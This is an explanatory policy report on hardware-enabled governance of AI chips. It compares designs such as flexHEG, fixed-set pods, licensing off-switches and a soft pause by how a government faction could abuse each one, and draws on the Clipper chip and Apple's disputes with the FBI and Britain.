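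Petrie and colleagues also mention the opposite arrangement, in which all or most of a group of governments must sign each license, to ensure international accountability. That would stop one government from approving a dangerous training run by itself. But if every government had to sign, any one of them could cut off the opposition's provider by refusing. Citizens are therefore safer if many governments must agree to stop a chip than if many must agree to let it run.

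Location checks can single out an owner too, so Petrie and colleagues suggest anonymous requests to the reference servers and chips that trust servers in several countries. They admit that an authority might then ignore every request that doesn't identify its sender. They would also like authorities to be able to prove which licenses they have issued. An authority can easily prove that it issued a license, but it is much harder to prove that it never issued a particular one.

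The designers also want legal limits, perhaps constitutional ones, on what rules governments may put on chips. These limits are a separate safeguard from the signatures, but they depend on courts and officials in the country where the abuse would happen, so they could fail at the same time as the government.

### Why limits on future rules proved too hard

One safeguard against approvers agreeing on abusive rules is for the chip to reject those rules even when every signature is valid. This was the permanent limit on later updates in the original vision, and Dalrymple still listed it as a requirement in February 2025. Two months later, Petrie and colleagues, including Dalrymple, concluded in a report that it was most likely infeasible, at least in early versions.

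One obstacle is defining what to forbid. Designers would need a formal language for writing rules, and would have to use it to define exactly what counts as a backdoor, a kill switch or "phoning home" (reporting to an authority). The language has to be general enough to express rules nobody has thought of yet but simple enough that people can work out what every possible rule would do, and these aims conflict.

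Rules that force chip owners to report to a regulator are hard to ban without also banning useful rules. In the 2024 interim report, Petrie and colleagues suggested that a chip could refuse to release a finished model until it received a signed confirmation that a regulator had certain information. A ban on chips contacting an authority would not cover this rule, because the chip itself would send nothing, yet the owner would still have to report to the regulator to get the model. A broader ban on any rule that waits for an outside signature would cover it, but would also forbid ordinary safety licenses.

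A permanent limit on updates also needs a bottom layer of firmware that nobody can update, because otherwise the keyholders could remove the limit. If that layer were too loose, a captor could get around it, and if it were too strict, it could block a rule that the world turned out to need. Only new chips could fix either mistake. An updatable chip with such a limit therefore contains a small fixed-function control, which has the same weakness as any other rule written years in advance.

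Dalrymple is optimistic about getting such code right. DARPA, the US military's research agency, ran a project called HACMS from 2013 to 2017, and Dalrymple thinks it showed that software with no exploitable bugs is possible and expects AI to make the necessary proofs much less work. These proofs would help with the bottom layer, but not much with the definitions. A proof can show that a program does what its specification requires, but people still have to decide whether the specification covers every way of making an owner report.

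The last obstacle is political. Even if the engineering worked, Petrie and colleagues see little guarantee that those who control the rules would limit their own power. The governments that most need limits would presumably be the least willing to accept them.

### What the designers fell back on

The rest of the original vision had problems too. Nobody can yet define many safety properties of advanced AI precisely enough for a chip to check them on its own, so owners would have to share some information with an authority. An untested enclosure might also have flaws, so inspectors would need to visit. They would need a register of who owns the chips and where they are, which the vision was supposed to make unnecessary.

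That is why Petrie and colleagues fell back on verification without forced updates as the best way to keep the spirit of the vision. Voluntary updates act as a kind of ratchet, because owners can refuse any version that gives them fewer options.

The design might also include binding commitments. An owner could place its chips under a ruleset that even the owner could not undo for a fixed time, and others could check that the commitment was in force. Two rival developers might each promise not to train a model above some size for six months, and renew the promise well before it expired so that each had warning if the other meant to stop. They could take turns committing a few more chips, so that neither had to trust the other all at once.

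A binding commitment, unlike an operating license, favors the chip's owner when it expires. The restriction ends, and anyone who wants to renew it needs the owner's agreement again. A government could compel that agreement by law, but it would have to do so openly and repeatedly.

### A model of whether states would stay

Verification without enforcement works only if states have reasons to keep to the agreement. Aarne and Petrie test this with a simple model of two rival blocs. Each bloc values staying in the agreement at 1. If one of them defects, the other finds out and an unrestricted AI race begins. Winning the race is worth *U*, and losing it is worth 0. The race ends in a catastrophe for both with probability *p*, which is also worth 0. The bloc that defects first wins with probability *q*, provided there is no catastrophe. Defecting pays if

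*q* × (1 − *p*) × *U* > 1

Aarne and Petrie take 1.5 as a reasonable value for *U* and 10% for *p*. If defecting first gives a 75% chance of winning, the expected value of defecting is 0.75 × 0.9 × 1.5, or about 1.01, which is slightly better than the value of 1 for staying. The tipping point is about 74%, but Aarne and Petrie round it to 75% in the main text and count that as stable.

The 10% comes partly from a 2023 survey of 2,778 machine learning researchers, in which the median respondent gave at least a 5% chance of outcomes as bad as human extinction. Aarne and Petrie argue that the risk would be higher in a race without coordination, and that a war between great powers should count as well. The value of 1.5 is much more of a guess. They say a state that valued territory and resources in proportion to their quantity would put the value of winning between 2 and 10, while a state content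 with its current position would put it near 1.

That guess matters a great deal. The table shows how likely the first defector must be to win before defecting pays.

| Value of winning (staying = 1) | 5% chance of catastrophe | 10% chance | One-third chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 70% | 74% | 100% |
| 2 | 53% | 56% | 75% |
| 3 | 35% | 37% | 50% |

If the other bloc detected a violation and responded immediately, the defector would have about a 50% chance of winning. An entry below 50% therefore means that no inspection system, however fast, could make the agreement stable. With a 10% chance of catastrophe, entries fall below 50% once winning is worth more than about 2.2. The agreement therefore looks stable between cautious states but unworkable between ambitious ones, unless both think a race would be very dangerous.

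Aarne and Petrie also state a shortcut that doesn't follow from their own inequality. They write that if *p* is greater than 1/*U*, the agreement is stable whatever the defector's chances. The correct condition is that *p* is greater than 1 − 1/*U*. The two conditions agree when *U* is 2. When *U* is 3, the printed one sets the risk threshold at 33% instead of 67%, so anyone relying on it would think some unstable agreements were stable.

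They admit that it is unrealistic to treat losing the race as no better than a catastrophe, since most states would rather be dominated by a human rival than destroyed. If losing were worth 0.2, the tipping point in the main example would fall from 74% to 70%, and at 0.5 to 61%. The model also ignores that a defector with a big lead could slow down and take more care, which would make defecting more attractive when the risk is high.

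A bloc that is already ahead may not want to join the agreement. If it has an 80% chance of winning, racing is worth 1.08 under the main assumptions, which is more than the agreement offers. It might still join if the other side made up the difference with concessions, or if it came to believe that the risk is 20%, which would lower the value of racing to 0.96.

The model's biggest gap in analyzing capture is that it gives each bloc a single set of values. A faction that has seized a government might care far more about winning than the country does, and less about a catastrophe that it expects to survive. Its value for *U* could be 3 even if the country's is 1.5. Capture in one country could therefore break a previously stable international agreement.

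### Why verification might hold up better

Aarne and Petrie expect chips that enforce the rules to make an agreement less stable because of what happens after somebody cheats, even though a state can't simply walk away from the rules.

Under a verification-based agreement, every bloc's chips can still run anything. If one bloc defects and the others detect it, they can immediately drop their own restrictions, so the first defector gains only a short lead. Its chance of winning stays close to 50%, and under the main assumptions defecting is then worth about 0.68, well below 1.

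Now suppose the chips enforce the rules, and one bloc finds a software flaw that lets it quickly unlock many of its own chips. Unlocking the other blocs' chips would require all the approvers to sign new rules, and the cheating bloc, as an approver, could refuse. The unanimity requirement, which is meant to protect everyone against abusive rules, would then keep the other blocs' chips locked while the cheater gained a lead. If this raised the cheater's chance of winning to 90%, defecting would be worth about 1.2. Aarne and Petrie think that even the possibility of such a one-sided failure might stop major states from signing.

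A different weakness of verification-based agreements is that they can collapse very suddenly. All the unrestricted chips would be available at once for whatever the agreement had prohibited, so the race that followed could be especially dangerous. In the model, that danger helps the agreement last by making defection less attractive, but it also makes any collapse worse.

Aarne and Petrie prefer verification, but they describe one situation in which enforcement would be more stable. If a state could cause a catastrophe or gain a decisive advantage by breaking the rules for just a few hours, other states would have no time to respond, and only chips that blocked the violation in advance would help. In April 2025 they did not find this particularly plausible. Their preference also depends on fast detection. A government can delay detection by hiding some chips and reporting them lost, and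 a verification-only chip in a secret data center will run whatever its owner wants.

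## What fixed and narrow designs would leave in a captor's hands

Quorums and expiry dates make the update power harder to misuse. Designers can also try to shrink the power itself, either by fixing some rules at the factory or by building chips that accept only certain kinds of change. To compare such designs, it helps to assume that the safeguards have already failed. In the invented election case, a ministry let the licenses lapse at a cloud firm that served an opposition party and two newspapers. Suppose a faction runs that ministry and has seized whatever keys the chips use. The harm it could do to the firm depends heavily on the chips' design.

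### A cap that nobody can adjust

RAND researchers proposed the "fixed set" in January 2024, while looking for ways to exempt some chips from US export controls. As O'Gara and colleagues describe it, a manufacturer groups chips into a pod and authorizes each one to exchange data at high speed only with the others. Links to anything outside the pod are very slow. The chips test themselves for unauthorized changes, such as an extra chip in the pod, and stop working if they find one.

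Slow links would restrict training much more than ordinary use. Sarbakysh and Moskvin (2026), in *De-risking Interconnect Limits for AI Verification*, use the example of DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model with 671 billion parameters (the model's adjustable numbers). During training, many copies of the model process different text and then exchange corrections to all their parameters. At two bytes per parameter, each group of chips holding a copy would have to send about 1.3 terabytes per step and receive the same amount. With a step every ten seconds, that is roughly 270 gigabytes a second. A group of 72 chips answering users' questions only has to receive and send text. Even at 10,000 tokens (short pieces of words) per second per chip, the traffic would be about 1.4 megabytes a second, almost 200,000 times less.

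Sarbakysh and Moskvin also tried this on two machines with four AI chips between them. Training sent about a gigabyte a second between the machines, while generating text sent about 10 kilobytes a second. Generating images sent the most data of any ordinary use, peaking at 700 kilobytes a second, and they suggest a limit of one megabyte a second. The test supports the principle, though it used small models and a software monitor that the chips' owner controls. For a real pod, Scher and Thiergart's *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) gives example connection speeds of more than 400 gigabits a second inside the pod and one megabit a second to the outside. The aim is to make large training runs take about 100 times longer.

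If the manufacturer wires these limits in, the faction has no key to seize. It can't lower the cloud firm's limit, see what the firm is running or make its chips stop. Repairs could bring back some discretion, however. Chips in large clusters fail fairly often, and O'Gara and colleagues don't know whether anyone could securely change a pod's membership to replace a broken one. If each replacement needed an official's signature, the faction could refuse to sign. This would be a very slow way to punish the firm, since at an invented failure rate of 5% a year, a 72-chip pod would still have about 56 working chips after five years.

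Control over sales would give the faction more power than control over repairs. If every AI chip came in a small pod, no company could train an advanced model, so manufacturers would more likely sell capped chips to some buyers and uncapped ones to others, and a government would decide which buyers got which. The faction could refuse uncapped chips to a company it disliked, much as it could refuse an export license today, but it couldn't affect the chips already in the company's data center.

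O'Gara and colleagues also describe an adjustable cap, which would be far more useful to a captor. Each chip has a cryptographic identity and regularly checks how many others it may connect to, cutting its connections if a regulator has lowered the number. The regulator could set a different number for each owner, based on what that owner is permitted to do. The faction could therefore split the cloud firm's clusters into groups too small to hold a large model, and the firm's customers would lose access to the best AI the next time the chips checked.

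Governments that chose the fixed version would give up a lot, because a cap on connections can't tell one model from another or require a safety test, and it allows any training that fits inside a pod. Sarbakysh and Moskvin leave open whether it would restrain reinforcement learning, in which a model improves by trial and reward. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* recommends fixed sets only in combination with mechanisms that track or limit total computing over time, and those mechanisms could easily require someone to hold keys again.

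A manufacturer could also set the wrong limit. The 1.4 megabytes a second in the DeepSeek example is about 11 megabits, more than ten times the one-megabit limit that Scher and Thiergart use as an illustration. A company that wired in one megabit for pods of that size might throttle busy chatbots, and it couldn't correct the mistake on chips it had sold. Sarbakysh and Moskvin would let a developer with unusual needs negotiate a higher limit. That works for a limit set in software, but an official who negotiates limits with each developer can favor friends.

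### Rights that a captor can't take away

A fixed rule can also protect a chip's owner against the authorities. Petrie and colleagues compare the baseline ruleset to a bill of rights. A chip that had fallen back on it could still run anything if the guarantee processor confirmed that the chip was in a small cluster with little bandwidth to the outside. Aarne and Petrie would match the permitted cluster size to the computing power that malicious actors could get anyway, such as a small cluster of consumer chips.

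If the ministry stopped renewing licenses, the cloud firm would face a downgrade instead of a shutdown. The opposition could still translate its leaflets with a small model but would lose access to the largest ones. The protection is modest, because the baseline is set at what people can get elsewhere. It mainly keeps the firm's customers from losing everything at once, which matters six weeks before an election. In the break-even model, a baseline lowers the added harm from a capture but doesn't make capture less likely.

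A baseline would also weaken threats between governments. Aarne and Petrie think the approvers might not need a procedure for extending old rules if chips could do most ordinary work after their rules expired. States might find majority voting easier to accept, since a state that disliked a new rule could let its chips revert to the baseline. Major states would probably still refuse any system that could shut them out of advanced AI research indefinitely.

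The drawback is that no authority could reliably ban anything below the floor. If researchers discovered that a small cluster could do something terrible, governments would have to rely on ordinary law enforcement until the old chips wore out.

Petrie and colleagues also consider letting authorities sign particular workloads as safe forever. A workload might be a specific model running with specific safeguards, or a widely used scientific simulation. A chip would run it without a license, even in a cluster too large for the small-scale exemption. If the authorities approved most popular models, most chips that run finished models wouldn't need an operating license, and only developers would have to apply for one. The ministry could then no longer hurt most of the firm's customers by withholding license renewals. If the newspapers used an approved model, the ministry could ignore the firm's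 renewal requests for years without affecting the newspapers.

The faction couldn't cancel old approvals, but it would decide on new ones. It could approve each new model from a friendly company and never reach a decision on a competitor's, leaving the competitor's customers with increasingly outdated models. Because an approval also covers a model's safeguards, the faction could insist on safeguards that stop the model from discussing a corruption scandal. Its approvals would also be permanent. If it approved a model built to identify protesters, a later government could outlaw the model but couldn't make the chips reject it.

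Petrie and colleagues worry about a more innocent mistake, since people may not learn how dangerous a model is until long after its release. They also warn that states able to approve their own workloads could undermine international rules. Requiring several states to sign each approval would reduce both problems, but it would presumably also lead to fewer approvals, and so less protection for citizens if a captor took control.

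### Rules that can only loosen

Voluntary updates can loosen controls but not tighten them, because owners won't install a version that takes options away. The faction could sign a rule requiring every chip to report to the ministry, and the cloud firm could ignore it.

How much this protects anyone depends on how strict the chips are when they are sold. If they start with few restrictions, the keys are of little use to a captor. But Aarne and Petrie describe a scenario where governments might want chips that are very strict from the start. A major accident would convince everyone that advanced AI is dangerous, without showing exactly how dangerous. New chips would then refuse all computations above a moderate size, and the authorities would add exceptions as they learned what was safe. Data centers that run approved models would get the new chips first, and research would gradually move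 to the new chips after a pause.

If updates can only add exceptions to a chip's restrictions, the keyholders decide what everyone may do next. If a faction took over in the third year, every exception from the first two years would survive, but the faction could withhold later ones or write them to suit its friends. This ratchet protects the freedoms people already have, so it offers little protection if the chips start with very few.

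Owners may also find it hard to refuse an update. Aarne and Petrie point out that newer chips could share advanced models only with chips that can prove they are running a recent enough version. They suggest this for a good reason, to ensure that models go only to chips that keep the models' safeguards in place. But a captor could put an abusive rule into the same version, and an owner who rejected the update would lose access to the newest models. Keyholders could promise to keep restrictions separate from useful features and security fixes, but a chip can't check whether they have done so honestly.

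The main drawback of a ratchet is that nobody can force an owner to patch a flaw. If the original firmware fails to block something it should, the owners who benefit will keep that firmware. The authorities also couldn't add a licensing requirement later or lower the size limit, even though Aarne and Petrie expect that better algorithms could eventually make computations below the limit dangerous.

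A government that knows it can never tighten the rules has a good reason to start with stricter ones than it would otherwise choose, and to relax them slowly because it can't undo a mistake. This safeguard against abuse might therefore lead to more control in ordinary times.

### Chips that only report

An owner can use a verification-only flexHEG, which doesn't block anything, to prove many things, even that it has not trained a large model. Suppose a data center has 1,000 chips, which gives it 720,000 chip-hours in a 720-hour month. If the owner shows that its chips spent 500,000 of those hours serving customers, 150,000 running weather simulations and 70,000 idle, it has accounted for the full capacity, which leaves no room for a secret training run.

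With these chips, the faction could not stop the cloud firm's computing, but it could pass a law that demands certain proofs and punishes refusal. Aarne and Petrie argue that owners would always know what they were proving and could turn down an illegal demand, so nobody could use the chips for arbitrary surveillance. This would give some protection against a rogue official but much less against a faction that writes the laws. For example, the faction could require monthly proof that the firm's customers had used only approved models. Today the firm could answer that it has no reliable way to prove this, but with verification chips it would have to produce the proof or openly refuse.

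Aarne and Petrie accept that the chips would make some reporting requirements easier to impose, but say that surveillance is already relatively easy for a state intent on it. They are probably right about surveillance of individuals, who leave plenty of records elsewhere. The chips would add more to surveillance of companies, which can now keep much of what happens in their data centers private.

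Authorities might also decide that reports aren't enough. CNAS (2024) proposed operating licenses to enforce the rules when, for instance, a chip's user refuses legally required verification. Adding such licenses to a verification-only system would give it an off-switch, and the faction could decide what counted as a refusal. A manufacturer could make this harder by connecting the guarantee processor so that it can read the chip's traffic but can't interrupt it. Adding an off-switch that the guarantee processor enforces would then require new hardware, as well as a new law and a signed update.

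With chips that only report, governments give up the ability to stop anyone directly. Reports deter only people who fear the consequences, and Petrie and colleagues name two groups who may not: terrorists indifferent to punishment and states powerful enough to resist it. Reporting alone also offers no reassurance when a government says it has lost some of its chips. Aarne and Petrie note that licensing could rebuild confidence in that case, because the authorities could prove that they had denied licenses to the missing chips.

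### Promises that owners make

When Petrie and colleagues fell back on verification without forced updates, they added "and perhaps binding commitments". That addition matters a great deal for capture, because holding an owner to a promise the owner can't undo requires a guarantee processor that can stop the chip, not just read from it. Offering commitments would therefore put an enforcement mechanism on every chip, even though only the owner could switch it on.

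The faction couldn't switch it on either, but could order the owner to. It might require every cloud firm to commit for ten years to running only models that the ministry had licensed. If the faction lost power after two years, the next government could repeal the order, but the chips would enforce the commitment for another eight. Commitments usually have the advantage that they expire, but that helps little if they last longer than the chips.

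A small fixed-function control would help here. The manufacturer could permanently limit every commitment to, say, six months, so that the effects of an abusive order would end within six months of its being issued. Rival developers who wanted a longer agreement could renew their promises twice a year. They would have less certainty about the distant future, but they would be better protected against being locked in by a government that had since fallen.

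Commitments can also restrain a captor. Suppose a government has committed its own data centers to a limit on training until the end of December, and a faction seizes power in September. The faction can't exceed the limit on those chips for three months, which gives other countries some time to respond, but it would have no obligation to renew the limit in January.

Voluntary commitments are limited as a form of governance because they bind only the people who make them. Careful developers would sign up, perhaps on condition that their rivals did too, but the most reckless developer would be the least likely to.

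### One switch for everybody

In *d/acc* (2025), Vitalik Buterin describes a "soft pause" on AI hardware. He would first make people legally liable for the harm that AI does, and would turn to the pause only if he became convinced that something stronger was necessary. The pause would aim to cut the world's available computing by 90–99% for a year or two at a critical moment, to give people more time to prepare. Each industrial AI chip would contain a trusted component that let it keep running only with weekly signatures from three major international bodies, at least one of them with no military ties.

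Unusually, the same three signatures would work for every chip in the world. Buterin suggests that chips could also require cryptographic proof that the signatures had appeared on a blockchain, a public ledger that anyone can read, so that nobody could receive them in secret. The faction therefore couldn't use the signatures to cut off the cloud firm while other data centers kept running, or to pause everyone else and exempt itself. Buterin thinks a pause that governments enforced only by law would be much more likely to end up with exemptions for the military and others.

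Anyone who could withhold a single signature could stop all the chips within about a week. Suppose, with invented numbers, that each of the three bodies has a 1% chance of being captured each year, independently of the others. The chance that at least one is captured within ten years is 26%. If any two signatures were enough to keep the chips running, a captor would need to control two bodies to stop them, and the chance of that is 2.6%. The drawback is that a single body that spotted a real danger could no longer start a pause by itself.

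A captor might gain more from threatening a shutdown than from causing one. A government that controlled one of the three bodies could demand trade concessions in exchange for next week's signature. Other countries would believe the threat if that government had less to lose from a shutdown, for example because its economy relied less on AI. A faction fighting an election would find a shutdown harder to use, because stopping the opposition's cloud firm would also stop the AI used by banks, hospitals and the faction's own campaign. It might do so anyway if it expected to lose, and it could describe the shutdown as a safety measure.

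Buterin argues that the mere ability to pause would do developers little harm before a crisis. That is reasonable as far as developers are concerned, but a captor could threaten to use the switch as soon as enough of the chips were in service. He also argues that having to go online every week would be annoying enough to create strong pressure against extending the scheme to consumer hardware. That would probably help, although people have accepted many devices that go online far more often.

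The soft pause is an extremely blunt form of governance. It would restrict hospitals and reckless laboratories alike, and it has no mild option, so authorities would presumably hesitate to use it for anything less than an emergency. Buterin calls it a temporary stopgap, partly because he expects a laptop to match a supercomputer from about five years earlier.

### A fixed circuit with a free hand

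Petrie's embedded off-switch is much harder to alter than a flexHEG, but it gives a captor much more than the soft pause does. Petrie wants thousands of security blocks on a chip, in several independent designs, so that no single flaw can disable the control. Each block needs about 9,000 logic gates to check signatures and fewer than 100 to generate random numbers, which comes to under 40,000 transistors at four per gate. Ten thousand blocks would need about 400 million transistors, or roughly 0.5% of the 80 billion on an H100.

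Because the manufacturer wires in the authority's public keys, nobody can reprogram the blocks to demand a report or apply a new rule, and the main design stores no secret for a thief to extract. But someone still has to decide who gets a license. Petrie leaves that decision out of the paper's scope, though he mentions that domestic regulators or members of an international agreement might make it.

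The faction in the election case would need only the private keys. In Petrie's design, each license is issued for a single block's random number, so the authority can give licenses to one customer and withhold them from another. Buterin's soft pause doesn't allow this because its signatures work for every chip at once.

In one of his calculations, Petrie assumes two licenses per block per day. A million chips with 1,000 blocks each would then need two billion licenses a day, so software would have to issue them. Someone at the ministry could add the cloud firm to a list, and the software would skip its requests without an official having to refuse each one.

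Designers could try to hide which chip sent a request, since a random number doesn't reveal which chip produced it. But the authority could refuse to answer anonymous requests, and some of Petrie's backup designs would rule out anonymity altogether. One includes a block's permanent identity in each request. Others rely on secrets that the authority shares with individual blocks, so the authority has to know which block it is answering. Petrie includes these designs in case random number generators or wired-in cryptography turn out to be weak, so here making the control more secure against owners would leave them more exposed to the authority.

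Petrie suggests protecting the keys by requiring several independent parties to cooperate on each license. This would make the keys much harder to steal, but it would also let any essential party cut off a customer.

Petrie also thinks future versions could issue licenses for particular models or approved workloads and keep a tamper-resistant log of what the chips had done. The faction could then leave the firm's chips running and deny a license only to the model the opposition used, and the firm's other customers might never notice.

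Governments would give up very little by choosing this design. An authority that can refuse a license can attach any condition it likes, such as a safety audit or an inspection, and can change those conditions at any time without touching the chip. Whether the hardware is fixed is therefore a poor guide to the risk of capture. The risk depends more on whether anyone makes decisions about a chip after its sale, and whether those decisions can apply to one owner at a time.

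| Design | What a captor could do | Can it single out one owner? | What governments give up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed set with a wired-in cap | Refuse uncapped chips, and perhaps replacements for broken ones | Only through sales and repairs | Every rule except a cap on cluster size, and the chance to correct a bad cap |
| Adjustable cap | Break up an owner's clusters | Yes | Control over what happens inside a permitted cluster |
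| Baseline ruleset added to licensing | Reduce an owner to small-scale computing | Yes, but only down to the baseline | Control over small-scale computing, and reliable repair of loopholes |
| Irrevocable approvals | Refuse new approvals and give permanent ones to allies | Yes, through the choice of new models | The power to withdraw approval from a model that proves dangerous |
| Ratchet | Refuse to loosen the rules, or tie abusive rules to features that owners want | Partly, through the choice of exceptions | Forced patches and stricter rules later |
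| Verification-only | Use the law to demand proofs and punish refusal | Only through the law | The power to block a dangerous use |
| Binding commitments | Order owners to make long commitments | Only through the law | Control over anyone who won't commit |
| Soft pause | Halt every covered chip, or threaten to | No | Any measure milder than a general shutdown |
| Embedded off-switch | Stop any owner's chips, or everyone's | Yes | Very little |

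## What happened with earlier devices that were fixed or updatable

Petrie's embedded off-switch and most of the alternatives to it exist only on paper. But companies have already sold devices with some of the same features, and courts, customers and hackers have tested them. The closest to Petrie's design is a telephone chip from 1993. Nobody could reprogram it, yet it would have given the US government permanent power over everyone who used it.

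### The Clipper chip

In 1992, AT&T announced a device that plugged in between a telephone and its handset and encrypted calls well enough to make wiretaps useless. According to *Key Escrow from a Safe Distance* (Blaze, 2011), the National Security Agency (NSA) responded by hurriedly designing a different encryption chip that gave police a way to decrypt calls. Officials persuaded AT&T to use that chip instead and agreed to buy a significant quantity of the new devices, which sold for more than $1,000 each. AT&T recalled the original version. The government announced the new chip, called Clipper, in April 1993.

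Clipper relied on key escrow, in which someone other than the user keeps a copy of the key. Two Clipper chips encrypted each conversation with an 80-bit session key. Before decrypting anything, a chip had to receive a 128-bit access field from the chip at the other end. The field contained the sending chip's serial number (32 bits), the session key encrypted with a second key unique to that chip (80 bits), and a checksum for detecting errors (16 bits). Police could record the field along with the call, read the serial number using a key common to all Clipper chips, and take it to two escrow agencies. Each agency held one share of the chip's unique key, and both shares were needed to decrypt the session key and then the call.

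The designers split the power between two agencies, much as the flexHEG designers later proposed to split the power to sign updates. But one agency belonged to the Commerce Department and the other to the Treasury, so both answered to the president. The arrangement might have stopped a corrupt clerk but wouldn't have done much against a faction that controlled the executive branch.

Clipper was a fixed-function control, since no update could change what it did. It could still give police open-ended access to a phone's calls, because each chip's unique key never changed. Once the agencies had released that key, the police could decrypt every call they had already recorded from the phone and every call it made in future. A warrant might expire after 30 days, but only the officials' own discipline would stop them from continuing to listen.

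The NSA gave Matt Blaze, then a young researcher at AT&T's Bell Labs, a sample of a related device and allowed him to publish whatever he found. He wanted to know how the chip checked that users sent a genuine access field. The receiving chip didn't have the other chip's unique key, so it could check only the 16-bit checksum, which a made-up field would pass about once in 65,536 tries. A user could therefore have a computer try fields until the chip accepted one, then send that one. The call would go through with the NSA's strong encryption, and the police would recover nothing. Blaze's finding reached the front page of the New York Times in 1994.

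The flaw was in the hardware, so a longer checksum would presumably have required new chips. NIST (1994), the government's standards institute, replied that the technology still met its basic design objective and was available on a "strictly voluntary basis". Americans could buy other encryption, but exporting strong encryption required an arms license from the State Department, and the government offered to exempt Clipper products. Blaze calls this a carrot next to a stick. Verification-only AI chips also depend on owners being free to refuse updates, and a government that controls exports or sales can make refusing difficult without passing any law about the updates themselves.

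Clipper had failed by 1996, and NVIDIA cited that failure in its 2025 statement against off-switches. Blaze doubts that his paper was decisive. A database of everyone's keys would have been a very attractive target for spies, and by then software could encrypt calls almost for free, so few customers wanted to pay for a special chip. AT&T was the only company that made a full product with Clipper.

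The market is unlikely to protect AI chip owners in the same way. No software can replace 10,000 AI chips the way a free program can replace an encryption chip, and only a few companies make AI chips. If governments required a control on all new AI chips, buyers would have few alternatives for several years.

Clipper is also evidence about the benefit side of the break-even model. Officials warned that criminals would hide behind unbreakable encryption if the scheme failed. Blaze checked the government's wiretap statistics for 2010 and found that encryption had come up in 6 of 3,194 cases and had never prevented the police from getting their evidence. Investigators had found other ways to get it. By 2015, however, encrypted phones were giving the police real trouble, and a regulator who misses a dangerous training run might not get a second chance.

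### Apple and the FBI

In December 2015, two attackers killed 14 people in San Bernardino, California. The FBI recovered an iPhone that one of them had used. It had a warrant to search the phone but didn't have the passcode. The phone could erase its data after ten wrong guesses, according to *In re Search of an Apple iPhone*, the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's summary of the case.

On February 16, 2016, a magistrate judge in the U.S. District Court for the Central District of California issued the *Order Compelling Apple, Inc. to Assist Agents in Search*. It required Apple to help the FBI guess an iPhone's passcode by disabling automatic erasure, letting the FBI enter guesses electronically, and removing any delay that the software added between guesses. The hardware would still take about 80 milliseconds per guess, so a computer could try all 10,000 four-digit passcodes in about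 13 minutes, or a million six-digit ones in about 22 hours. Most of the phone's resistance to guessing was therefore in software that Apple could replace.

The FBI couldn't replace that software without Apple, because an iPhone runs only code that Apple has signed. The U.S. government (2016) made this the center of its argument in a brief that March. It argued that Apple's exclusive control over what its phones would run "keeps Apple close to its phones long after they are sold", so Apple could not deny any connection to a later crime, as a company that merely sells a product might. The government also used Apple's advertising against it. Apple had told customers that it could not bypass their passcodes on phones running iOS 8, the 2014 version of its operating system, but later changed the wording to say that it *would not* extract data for the police.

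The difference between "can't" and "won't" matters for AI chips too. A court can order a vendor to do something it has refused to do, but the order is useless if the vendor is unable to comply. A manufacturer that keeps the update keys for its chips and promises never to sign an abusive update is in the same position as Apple in 2016.

Apple refused. It warned in *A Message to Our Customers* (2016) that the software would amount to a master key, which could unlock any iPhone in someone's physical possession if it fell into the wrong hands. This was somewhat overstated, because the order called for software containing that one phone's unique identifier, and changing the identifier would invalidate Apple's signature. To use the software on another phone, a thief would also have needed Apple's signing key. Apple's stronger argument was that once it had written the software, it could re-sign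 it for another phone with very little work, and every later court could point that out. In 2015 and 2016 Apple objected to at least 11 federal court orders under the same 1789 law, the All Writs Act.

The software in the court order would have carried a valid signature and still run on only one device, because it was tied to that device's identifier. FlexHEG's designers hope that a ruleset applying to every chip will be hard to aim at a single owner, but holders of update keys could similarly sign firmware for all chips that behaves differently on a listed set of serial numbers. Those could be the chips in an opposition party's data center, for example. Publishing the code, as Dalrymple's version of flexHEG would require, would expose the targeting, but the signature check alone would not.

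The government also had a cruder option, which was to demand Apple's source code and private signature. CIO's *Government hints it may demand iOS source code, signing key* quotes a footnote in the March brief saying the FBI had not asked for them because it thought Apple would find that "less palatable". The footnote added that Apple could hand them over if it preferred, which would mean less work for its programmers. Lavabit, an email provider that filed a brief on Apple's side, had already faced a similar demand. Its owner closed the service in 2013 after a court ordered him to surrender its private encryption key.

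Requiring a quorum of signers in several countries to approve updates would help a lot against this kind of pressure. If iPhone software had needed signatures from firms in the United States, Germany and Japan, the California court could have compelled only one of them. A single vendor's key offers no such protection, and the manufacturer of an updatable chip is a government's obvious first target.

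No appeals court ruled on the dispute. On March 21, the government asked for a delay because an outside party might be able to open the phone, and a week later it reported that it had the data and dropped the case. The judge canceled her order on March 29, six weeks after issuing it. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Race to unlock San Bernardino shooter’s iPhone was delayed* (2018), the phone held only information about work and revealed nothing about the plot.

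The FBI's internal conduct is the part of this case most relevant to capture. The DOJ Office of the Inspector General's *DOJ OIG Releases Report on the Accuracy of FBI Statements* found that the head of the unit that eventually obtained a way into the phone had only begun looking for one on the eve of the court filing, which rested partly on the idea that only Apple could help. The inspector general concluded that officials had not made false statements but that the FBI's units had failed to coordinate. However, the Los Angeles Times reports that the FBI had regarded the phone as "the poster child case" for its wider campaign on encryption, and that the head of its cryptographic unit was frustrated when the lawsuit had to end. Officials who want a general power have good reason to ask for it first in the case where refusing looks worst, so an AI chip authority's first request would probably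 concern a terrorist's data center.

### Britain's order over encrypted backups

Apple also protected itself by changing its products so that it had less to hand over. The 2014 software had already put most data on a locked iPhone out of Apple's reach. On later models, Apple tied the keys protecting a user's data to the installed operating system, so that loading a different one without the owner's passcode would not unlock the data. A special version of the operating system like the one the FBI wanted would be much less useful against such a phone. In late 2022, Apple began offering Advanced Data Protection, which encrypts most of a user's online backups with keys that exist only on the user's devices.

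Britain objected to that last step. Under the Investigatory Powers Act 2016, the interior minister can issue a technical capability notice, which orders a company to keep the ability to supply data to the authorities. The company may not tell anyone about the notice. Apple received one about its encrypted backups early in 2025. A court filing described it as covering iCloud users anywhere in the world, according to Computer Weekly's *Court dismisses Apple’s appeal against Home Office backdoor*.

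Apple stopped offering the feature in Britain rather than build a back door, so new users there could no longer choose end-to-end encryption for ten kinds of data, including backups, photos and notes. Apple said it could not switch the feature off for existing users, who would have a period of time to do it themselves if they wanted to keep using their iCloud accounts. Apple did not control the keys on their devices, but it did control the service those devices depended on. An owner of an AI chip who can refuse updates, but needs the manufacturer's cloud software or the newest models, could face the same choice.

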